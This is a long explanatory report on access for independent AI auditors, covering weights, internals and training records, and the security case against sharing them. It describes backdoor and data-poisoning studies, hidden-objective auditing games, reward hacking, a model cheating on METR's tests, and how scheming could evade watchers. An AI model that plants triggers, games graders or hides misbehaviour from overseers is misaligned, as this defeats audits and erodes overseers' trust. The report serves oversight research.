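The three best tools were all black-box. Each makes the model write something other than a normal reply, and its training to keep secrets may not cover that kind of output. In raw text completion, for example, the auditor leaves out the chat format and lets the model continue a document, much as a base model would. The helper model's role was to generate a wide variety of inputs.

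The five tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and on good examples of secrecy. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same kind of secrecy training. On the KTO models, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

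Steering towards honesty did the most damage. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, they identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, because it couldn't get from this relevant evidence to the right hypothesis.

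Tools that use a model's internal states sometimes helped. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 of 16 with a tool that answers questions about activations. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

*AuditBench* is good evidence that internal access doesn't automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence that it has little to offer. The black-box tools gained roughly 17 to 23 points from the helper model, which created new inputs for each investigation. Several of the internal tools, including the sparse autoencoders, used a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, and the activations from these may contain little trace of a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The researchers also used a fairly small model as the auditor, and they expect the gap between having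 a tool and using it well to narrow as agents improve.

The planted behaviours also differ from naturally occurring ones, in ways that could overstate or understate the value of internal access. Narrow fine-tuning leaves clear internal traces, which should make internal tools look better than they would on a real problem. But the planted behaviours didn't include test awareness, the problem for which the argument for internal access is strongest. *AuditBench* measures whether an auditor can name a hidden behaviour, not whether steering can reveal how a model would act if it didn't suspect a test.

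Developers could act on the black-box results now by lifting two restrictions for evaluators. Commercial chat interfaces usually impose the chat format, which prevents raw text completion, and they often prevent the user from writing the start of the model's reply. Lifting these restrictions would expose no weights or activations, and in *AuditBench* that kind of access, combined with a helper model, was more useful than any of the internal tools.

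## Why developers resist sharing base weights

Developers rarely discuss base weights by name, and their public reasons concern access in general. Anthropic cites misuse and commercial sensitivity. OpenAI cited misuse in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that once the technology matured "it could be used for disinformation or propaganda". OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and in the meantime adopted "partnership-based model sharing", which treated selected outsiders differently from the public.

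Hurel and colleagues, whose workshops included staff from frontier developers, say the companies' core concern is that intellectual property could leak and that the model could be reverse-engineered or compromised. Google, which supported the study, has the same concern.

### What a competitor could do with a copy

Model weights are worth stealing because training a frontier model costs far more than running it. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, someone with a copy could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4.

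The thief could also undercut the developer. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on training and sells 100 trillion tokens before retiring the model. It has to charge $2 per million tokens on top of its running costs to recover the training cost. A competitor with a stolen copy has no training cost to recover.

The competitor could then train the model on its own customers' tasks, remove the refusals and change the style until the origin was hard to recognise. It could also distil the model on its own machines, without rate limits or account bans, using the probability of every token as well as the text. Some rivals seem willing to put great effort into distilling models even without the weights. The US advisory on distillation accuses six China-based companies of such attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

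A copy also shows how the developer built the model. The dimensions of the weight tables give the number of layers and the width of each, and the settings needed to run the model show how many parameters are active for each token. A rival can use these to estimate what the model costs to serve, how many chips the developer needs, and how far it could afford to cut its prices. Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. If a trillion-parameter model uses only 50 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 100 billion operations, a twentieth of what its full size suggests. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model.

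The argument applies most strongly to competitors that courts can't reach. A company that openly sold a stolen model in the United States or Europe would risk a ruinous lawsuit, though one that only studied the model's architecture might never be caught.

The value of a copy also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued and chip prices stayed the same, a rival could match a $200 million model for about $50 million after 16 months. Free alternatives reduce the value further, because a rival has less reason to steal a model if it can download one nearly as good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think open-weight models are helping China close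 the gap with the United States.

The competitive case for withholding weights is therefore fairly weak for old models and strong for new ones. But tests that could affect a release have to happen when the weights are most valuable.

### Is the base model worth more than the finished assistant?

That depends on what the thief lacks.

| Who has the file | What they lack | More useful model |
| --- | --- | --- |
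| Rival with a strong post-training team but few chips | The result of an expensive pretraining run | Base |
| Company that wants a product immediately | Post-training data and skill | Finished |
| Criminal group | Almost everything except a use for the model | Finished, with refusals removed |
| Rival studying the developer's methods | Knowledge of what each stage of training did | Both |

A rival with its own post-training methods might prefer the base model to the finished assistant, because it could apply those methods without first undoing another company's refusals, style and product habits. A developer may also build several releases on one pretrained model. A stolen base model could give a rival the foundation of products the developer has not yet announced, and it would keep its value longer than any one version of the assistant.

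Much of what customers now pay for comes from post-training. Turning a base model into an agent that can complete a day's programming work takes large sets of practice tasks, reliable ways to score them and a lot of reinforcement learning. The finished weights contain the results of this work, along with most of what the model learned in pretraining. Refusals also provide little protection, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove them.

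The finished model is probably more valuable to most thieves. A developer that would trust an evaluator with the finished weights would therefore have only modest extra reasons to withhold the base model. The main one is that someone can learn more from having both models than from having either alone. They can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where post-training changed the model most, although this wouldn't reveal the tasks or data that caused the changes. Evaluators want both models for much the same reason.

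### Know-how that leaves with people

An evaluator can easily remember that a developer solved a training problem by changing the order of its data, even though they can't memorise a trillion weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry such knowledge from one to another. METR and Apollo Research have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly.

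RAND's later study suggests this is a serious problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that algorithmic know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It can leak through a conference talk or a screen a visitor sees. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres, though he was an insider rather than an evaluator.

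Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements and separation of duties. An evaluator could also assign separate teams to competing developers, but each team would then be less able to notice when a model is unusual, because it would have seen fewer companies' models.

The risk of exposing know-how has little to do with weights, however. Someone who runs approved tests on a base model learns much less about how the developer trained it than someone who works inside the company and reads its internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that greater exposure when they agreed to embedded assessments in 2026, so they would find it hard to cite protecting know-how as the main reason for refusing remote computation on the weights.

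### A terabyte in two hours

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, but slower channels make copying much harder.

| Channel | Speed | Time to transfer one terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast office connection | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
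| Server with a cap on outgoing data | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| One stream of model replies | 100 tokens, or about 400 bytes, per second | 79 years |

RAND considers the weights' size an advantage for the defender, because a very large transfer is easier to notice and block. For its higher security levels, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers. Its experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously hinder legitimate use.

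The developer loses this advantage once an evaluator has a copy, because it has already permitted the large transfer. The developer can close an account within minutes, but it can't retrieve weights that strangers have downloaded. A contract would let it sue the evaluator, though a small non-profit couldn't pay for the loss.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten evaluators each hold a copy, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If a leak would cost the developer $500 million, the developer's expected loss is about $48 million a year.

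The developer bears nearly all of the loss from sharing its weights, while most of the benefit of a better evaluation goes to others. Competitors that keep their own weights private may also benefit. A company could therefore have sound commercial reasons to refuse even if sharing would be better for society. Letting evaluators work with the weights without receiving a copy changes these incentives far more than a stricter contract would.

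### Theft by states and criminals

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They include phishing, bribery, reading signals that leak from hardware, and armed break-ins. The study drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* discloses that one of the study's authors, Dan Lahav, is Irregular's chief executive. The company evaluates the security of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how seriously developers take security.

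RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A small evaluator would struggle to meet even SL3, which requires hired experts continuously trying to break in, staff with experience of advanced attackers, and suppliers whose security matches the evaluator's own.

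Sharing weights creates another copy, and a thief can choose the least protected one. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route, and warns that third-party auditors with access to internal networks could give attackers a way in. It cites hackers who reached the customer records of the US retailer Target through a heating and ventilation contractor, and others who used a subcontractor's login to breach the US government's personnel office. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar lapse in AI, in which a contractor for Anthropic left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning, although nobody appears to have misused it.

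The added risk depends on the difference between the two organisations' defences. If the developer has reached SL3 and the evaluator SL2, giving the evaluator a copy mainly helps crime syndicates and insiders. A top-priority operation by a major state could probably steal the weights from either organisation, so the extra copy would only save that attacker some effort. Developers' warnings about the most capable states are therefore a weaker argument against sharing than the risk from less capable attackers, at least until developers can stop those states themselves.

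RAND's findings support restricting copies of the weights much more strongly than refusing access to them. Its experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to use the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought that was unnecessary. RAND proposed that people work through restricted interfaces that are hard to copy from, which would suit evaluators as well as employees.

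Governments now treat access as a security matter too. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it had no other easy way to comply.

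The order concerned use of the models, and the US government would presumably worry more about copies of the weights. A developer that gave weights to the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, would be taking a legal and political risk as well as a technical one. Keeping the weights on American servers may not remove that risk, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

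### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, one of the most capable models of its time. Someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it and Meta could not take it back. RAND counts this as the one clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It says there was arguably a second, a leak from the French company Mistral that the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

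Hurel and colleagues attribute the LLaMA leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta had vetted the recipients, but it distributed the model without restricting access to the underlying files. Vetting could not stop a recipient, or someone with access to a recipient's files, from sharing them.

The leak is strong evidence against distributing downloadable copies to a large group. It is much weaker evidence against sharing weights with one evaluator who has a secure facility, and almost no evidence against giving access to an evaluator who never receives the file. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate their threat categories involves a contracted evaluator leaking a closed model's weights. However, this is only weak evidence that sharing weights with evaluators is safe, because evaluators have rarely held such weights.

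### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to match kinds of access with security risks in May 2026. They distinguish seven threats:

- **Model theft** means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or through distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about how a model was made to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation** is a lasting change to the model, such as a backdoor.
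- **Jailbreaks** get round the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure** is a leak that nobody intended.
- **Credential compromise** is the theft of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence** means that access remains open after the evaluation ends.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these threats and list it in a separate column.

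A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps significantly, and low means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues considered the combination not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
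| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
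| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Query access is rated medium for theft because of distillation, and high for jailbreaks because an attacker can study how the model refuses. Read access to internals is the only type rated high for theft, since it can include the weights themselves. It is also rated high for accidental exposure, because a badly configured storage folder could make the weights public without an attack.

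Access that lets evaluators change a model's internals has more high risk ratings than any other kind, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest overall. Someone who can write to the weights can plant a backdoor or remove safety training, and may keep doing so if nobody closes the account. The risk of theft is rated only medium.

System prompts and similar configuration settings can help an attacker design a jailbreak. Training data is rated high for reconstruction because a rival can use it to learn how the developer made the model. Evaluation results matter mainly because they list known weaknesses. An attacker could hide a backdoor in tools and connected systems to keep their access. Computing infrastructure is a valuable target, and its misuse is especially hard to detect and stop.

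The ratings came from expert workshops and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Their claim that queries are among the two safest kinds of access fits poorly with their own table. If low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, queries score 13, the same as training data, while configuration scores 9 and tools score 5. Changing internals scores highest, at 18, followed by computing infrastructure at 16 and reading internals at 14. This count is crude, but it supports their judgement about the riskiest access better than their judgement about the safest.

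A bigger limitation is that the matrix has a single row for reading internals, which covers everything from a few selected activations to the complete weights. A developer could cite that row's high rating for theft when refusing to share probe scores, even though an evaluator who receives only those scores can't copy the weights.

The high rating for changing internals has a similar problem. Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a change that affects all later users. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't affect those users unless the developer releases that copy by mistake. The rating fits write access to the version the public uses, but evaluators don't need that access.

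The matrix also shows the total risk from each kind of access, but a developer deciding whether to admit an evaluator needs to know the added risk. Members of the public can already search for jailbreaks, so one more tester with an ordinary account adds very little risk. Letting an evaluator read the model's internals adds more, because few outsiders can already do so.

### Motives that others attribute to developers

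Some critics suspect developers have other reasons. The forum post *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* argues that companies fear headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things. It also mentions a theory that companies withhold access so that safety researchers will have to come and work for them, but says this probably doesn't matter much. The post is about researchers in general and explicitly excludes auditors assessing a particular model, who may have a contract that limits what they publish.

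Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access. The fear is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why developers refuse to share weights in particular. The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests made headlines, and METR reached it without access to the weights.

RUSI's commentary suggests that companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access for a different reason, which is that the office is a regulator. A regulator may be able to penalise a developer as well as embarrass it, as a private evaluator could. This would give a company reason to limit any access that might reveal a problem, from ordinary queries to weights.

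These are outsiders' inferences, and the stated reasons may still be true. A company can sincerely worry about theft and also be glad of an excuse to avoid scrutiny. One way to test a stated reason is to offer an arrangement that removes the risk. If a developer says it fears copying but also refuses to run an evaluator's tests on its own servers, it needs to give another reason.

### If the weights never leave the developer's servers

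The table compares how well each objection holds up when an evaluator can compute on the weights but has no copy.

| Objection | Does it still hold? |
| --- | --- |
| A rival could run the model or sell an adapted version | No, unless someone breaks into the developer's servers |
| A rival could distil it without limits | Mostly no, because the developer can cap and log queries |
| A rival could learn its architecture and running costs | Partly, because outputs and activations reveal some details |
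| Evaluators could carry know-how to competitors | Yes |
| The developer could not undo a leak | No for the weights, yes for any results or transcripts that leave |
| Hackers could get in through the evaluator | Partly, because a stolen login would give them the evaluator's permissions |
| Evaluators could publish embarrassing results | Yes |
| Supervising outsiders takes staff time | Yes, and probably more than sending them a file |

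Developers can reasonably worry that an evaluator might reconstruct the weights from activations. Many layers multiply their input by a table of weights. Suppose a table has the rows (*w*₁, *w*₂) and (*w*₃, *w*₄). The input (1, 0) produces the output (*w*₁, *w*₃), and the input (0, 1) produces (*w*₂, *w*₄), so these two readings reveal all four weights. A table with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and an evaluator could solve for all of them from 10,000 sufficiently varied readings of the activations on both sides of the table.

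But this attack requires a lot of data. Each output number gives one equation, so recovering a given number of weights takes at least as many output numbers. If the developer let an evaluator take away 10 gigabytes of activations, at two bytes per number, the evaluator would have 5 billion numbers, enough to recover at most about 5 billion weights, or 0.5 per cent of a trillion-parameter model. The developer could reduce the risk further by withholding activations from neighbouring points in the network.

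The same limit would hinder some legitimate work. At a width of 10,000, 5 billion numbers cover only 500,000 tokens at a single layer, and training a probe or a sparse autoencoder can take far more tokens. Evaluators could avoid the limit by training them on the developer's machines and taking away only the results. The developer would then have to check that the evaluator's code didn't hide weights in those results, which is easier for a short list of scores than for a large file.

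A stolen login is also less damaging under this arrangement. The thief could run the evaluator's permitted operations, subject to the same caps and logs, until the developer noticed and closed the account, but could not copy the model. If the evaluator had permission to use a helpful-only model, the thief could still do real harm in that time, so the developer would need strong authentication.

The remaining difficulty is largely engineering. Developers' own researchers already run probes, steering experiments and fine-tuning on these models. To let outsiders use the same tools, a developer must separate the tools from its other internal systems and restrict what outsiders can export. For a company about to release a model, this work may be a more immediate obstacle than the risk of theft.

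## What training data and training records add

An evaluator with access to all of a model's weights still sees only the result of training. Some safety claims are about the training itself, and models trained differently can behave alike. A model may fail virology questions because its developer removed the relevant text from the data, because later training suppressed the knowledge, or because the model was too weak to learn it.

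Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing to include development as well as deployment. Four claims about development are especially hard to check from the finished model.

| Claim | What the finished model can show | Records that bear on it directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer filtered out hazardous material | Whether the model lacks the knowledge, as far as the tests reach | Data composition, filter rules and logs |
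| The test questions were not in the training data | Unusually good recall of their exact wording | A searchable copy of the data |
| Nobody planted a hidden behaviour | The behaviour, if someone happens to trigger it | Data from every stage of training, with its sources, and checkpoints |
| Training did not reward deception | Deception that appears during tests | Reward definitions, checkpoints, and training transcripts with their scores |

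### Was the hazardous material filtered out?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, and published the kind of detail an auditor would want from a developer. Their filter first checked each document against a list of biological terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the dataset without further checks.

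One version of the researchers' filter removed the remaining documents. In another, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored some of them. The first version removed 9.36 per cent of the documents in that phase and the second removed 4.96 per cent. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "filtering out hazardous biology".

O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much was removed or how they judged the result.

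To check such a claim, an auditor would need the list of terms, the classifier and its threshold, the number of documents removed at each stage, and a sample of the documents the filter kept. Many of the filter's mistakes should be among documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold, so sampling those would be more useful than sampling at random. If 3,000 random documents contain nothing hazardous, the 3/*n* bound puts the hazardous share below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 300,000 hazardous documents in a set of 300 million.

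Evaluators often care more about what the model knows than about the filter, and testing the model measures that more directly. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just suppressed. But the tests were multiple-choice questions on a proxy for dangerous biology. Any test covers only part of a subject, and filter records help evaluators assess the rest.

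Even a perfect filter doesn't make the product safe. The filtered models could still use biological information that the researchers put in the prompt, so a model with web search might look up what the filter removed.

### Did the model see the test questions?

Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the problems in some field, but 20 of the 100 questions in a test were in its training data and it memorised the answers. Its expected score is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. An evaluator who sees only the score can't distinguish this model from a more capable one that has never seen the test.

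This error makes dangerous-capability tests overstate how dangerous a model is, but it can make behavioural tests overstate how safe it is. A model trained on published deception scenarios, along with discussion of how a good model should respond, may behave well only in those scenarios.

Log-probabilities can hint at whether a model was trained on a test question. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the question's exact wording than to several careful paraphrases, the original may have been in its training data. Searching the training data would be more direct, but the evaluator doesn't want to reveal secret test questions, and the developer doesn't want to share the dataset.

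To get round this, the evaluator can convert short passages from the test into digital fingerprints that are hard to turn back into text. The developer runs the same conversion on its training data and reports any matches. This catches exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and practice problems that another model generated after exposure to the test.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

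In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game that provides the clearest comparison of auditors with and without training data. A red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four blue teams tried to find it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only an ordinary interface and failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast in discussing how much access auditors need.

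*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists three approaches to this kind of audit: analysing the training data, querying the model, and studying its internals. An auditor with the data can search it by keyword or by meaning, or group similar documents and look for clusters that don't belong. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the work of Marks and colleagues as showing that sparse autoencoders, an internal method, can recover hidden objectives, whereas asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

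The result supports the case for deeper access and is often cited for it. All three successful teams had both the training data and the weights, however, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take one group of teams with only the data and another with only the weights.

Showing that access made a difference would take many more teams. If access made no difference and every team had an even chance of success, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that the three teams with data would succeed and the one without it would fail. The teams may also have differed in skill.

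Using a single model is at least as serious a limitation, because how a behaviour is planted strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours through invented documents, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues, and others through example conversations. With the best tool, the AI auditor identified 83 to 87 per cent of the behaviours planted through documents. Its overall success rate with that tool was 58 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for those planted through conversations.

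Documents of this kind should also make training data unusually informative. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed it. Anyone who read even a few of them would learn what the behaviour was. But a harmful objective that emerged because training accidentally rewarded it might not be described in any document. *AuditBench* doesn't measure how much more informative training data is in the first case than in the second, because none of its tools reads that data.

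### Searching for 250 documents

In these experiments, the planted material made up much of the fine-tuning data. An attacker who plants text on the public web would control a far smaller share of a pretraining dataset. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how small that share can be for the attack to still work.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

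Earlier studies assumed an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered far more than the percentage. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

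The percentage still matters to an auditor because it determines how hard the planted documents are to find. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. If the clean documents were about the same length as the planted ones, the dataset had about 155 million documents, and roughly 1 in 620,000 was planted. An auditor reading documents at random would need to read almost two million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a planted one.

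An automated scan of the whole dataset avoids the sampling problem but produces many false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean documents, it flags about 155,000 of them. Even if it also catches all 250 planted documents, only about 1 in 620 flagged documents is planted.

Each planted document in this study contained a long run of random tokens, and all of them shared the same trigger, so an auditor could have found them fairly easily by scanning for gibberish or for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. Planted documents written in ordinary prose, with varied triggers, would be much harder to find.

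Lamerton and Roger tested a scanner on less obvious training data, which they had used to give small models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. Their black-box audits of these models found nothing unless the auditor already knew who the politician was. For the scan, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random transcripts from the training data and rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5.

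| Planted share of the data | Planted transcripts expected in 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Reading the training data worked where questioning the model had failed, and a single flagged transcript could prompt an investigation. But the counts are very small, and even the lowest share of planted data is about 20,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

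A search of the training data may miss a planted trait because sometimes nothing in the data looks suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the problem may be less serious for developers who train all of a model's weights. Even so, finding nothing suspicious in the data would not prove that nobody planted anything.

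The evidence for the threat also has limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They used models much smaller than frontier models and tested only simple behaviours.

Auditors have one lasting advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first. If an incident later reveals a trigger, one search can find every document that contains it, provided the developer has kept the data. Auditors could therefore benefit from asking the developer to commit to keeping the dataset, even if nobody outside the company may search it yet.

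### Did training reward deception?

A developer can reward deception without meaning to. Suppose a model attempts a coding task eight times, and the scoring procedure gives 1 point if the final report says that the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model fails every time, but it admits this in only six reports and claims success in the other two. Under GRPO, the method described earlier, the two false reports get values of about +1.7 and the six honest ones about −0.6, so training makes false reports more likely.

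The finished model might show this habit in tests, or it might have learned to make false statements only when the input suggests that no one will check. An auditor with the scoring rule could spot the flaw in this simple case. If training used thousands of more complicated rules, the auditor would also need the training transcripts and their scores to see which false statements received above-average rewards and how often.

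Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises a July 2026 paper which found that reinforcement learning in production increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking need not involve deception, but it can lead a model to deceive when its grader rewards a false report.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the whole of post-training. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Apollo Research, a final model can hide scheming if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant while people are watching, and if its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to work out what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might fail one of these conditions,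 for example by writing out a plan that later training teaches it to leave unwritten.

The simplest assessment is to run the same tests on checkpoints from throughout training. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and return the transcripts, which Apollo Research thinks companies should start doing immediately. Giving the evaluator direct access to the checkpoints is more useful, because a surprising result often suggests another test.

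Checkpoint tests show how the model behaves in the evaluator's scenarios, but not whether the same behaviour occurred in training and earned a reward. To find out, the evaluator has to inspect the training examples, the reinforcement learning tasks, the scoring procedures and the model's attempts. Interpreting the attempts also requires technical settings, such as how the developer grouped them for comparison. In the coding example above, a false report gets a positive value only in comparison with the other seven attempts, so an evaluator who doesn't know the grouping can't tell what training encouraged.

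Training records also help show why a model learned to deceive, which affects the remedy. If the cause was one faulty dataset, the developer can remove that dataset, but the problem is much harder to fix if hundreds of tasks each gave deception a slight advantage. Apollo Research worries that staff under pressure to release a model will tend to favour the simpler explanation.

Apollo Research also wants developers to record how they reacted to problems during training. For example, staff might notice alarming thoughts in a model's chain of thought and respond by adding a dataset of better-looking reasoning. This may be sensible once, but doing it every time something alarming appears comes close to training directly against the chain of thought, which METR credited OpenAI with avoiding. A log of the developer's decisions could show whether this happened.

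The case for assessing checkpoints depends on scheming being easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo Research calls this likely but very uncertain, and acknowledges that a model could become deceptive without detectable signs at any stage. Anthropic's snapshots of a version of Mythos 5, in which awareness of graders rose during training, show that checkpoints can help trace where a tendency came from, but they aren't an example of a warning sign that appeared and then vanished.

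Apollo Research also has a stake in this argument, since it intends to carry out such assessments. Its pilot at OpenAI will examine training for signs that it rewards subversion. But the argument for inspecting rewards and transcripts doesn't depend on Apollo's theory of scheming, because records of what training rewarded are the obvious evidence for checking a claim that it did not reward deception.

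An evaluator can examine checkpoints and training data while training continues, so this work need not delay a release. Tests of the final model have to wait until it exists.

### Why developers guard these records

Training data and post-training methods could help a rival build several models, including ones better than the original, whereas stolen weights give it only one. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high risk for capability reconstruction for much the same reason. The most valuable part may be the developer's choices about which data to keep, how often to repeat it and which tasks to train the model on, rather than the weights or the public web pages. Rivals can collect those pages themselves.

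Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that fits into a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much can leave. These limits don't protect know-how that an evaluator can remember, such as which supplier makes the best training tasks or which change to the scoring procedure fixed a problem.

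Sharing training data also creates a copyright risk. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work, and a full list of sources could help them find further claims. An evaluator's notes might also become evidence if a court ordered their release. Secure servers don't remove this risk, because it comes from what the evaluator learns. It is a substantial reason to withhold a list of sources, but a poor reason to refuse a search for a suspected trigger, because the search need not reveal where any document came from.

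Training data may also contain personal information from web pages, contractors' work or users' conversations. Goyal and colleagues list its exposure among companies' reasons for limiting access. Withholding the dataset doesn't fully protect the people in it, since outsiders can sometimes extract training data by querying a model. Hurel and colleagues cite a demonstration on GPT-2. But reading a person's messages in a dataset is much easier than extracting them from a model, so a developer would have good reason to remove names and contact details before an inspection.

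### What partial disclosure leaves unverified

Developers could share some of this information without sharing all of it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for training data, from a summary of topics, to proportions, to a full breakdown with controlled searches. Apollo Research suggests several ways to begin inspecting post-training data.

| What the developer provides | What the evaluator can learn | What remains unverified |
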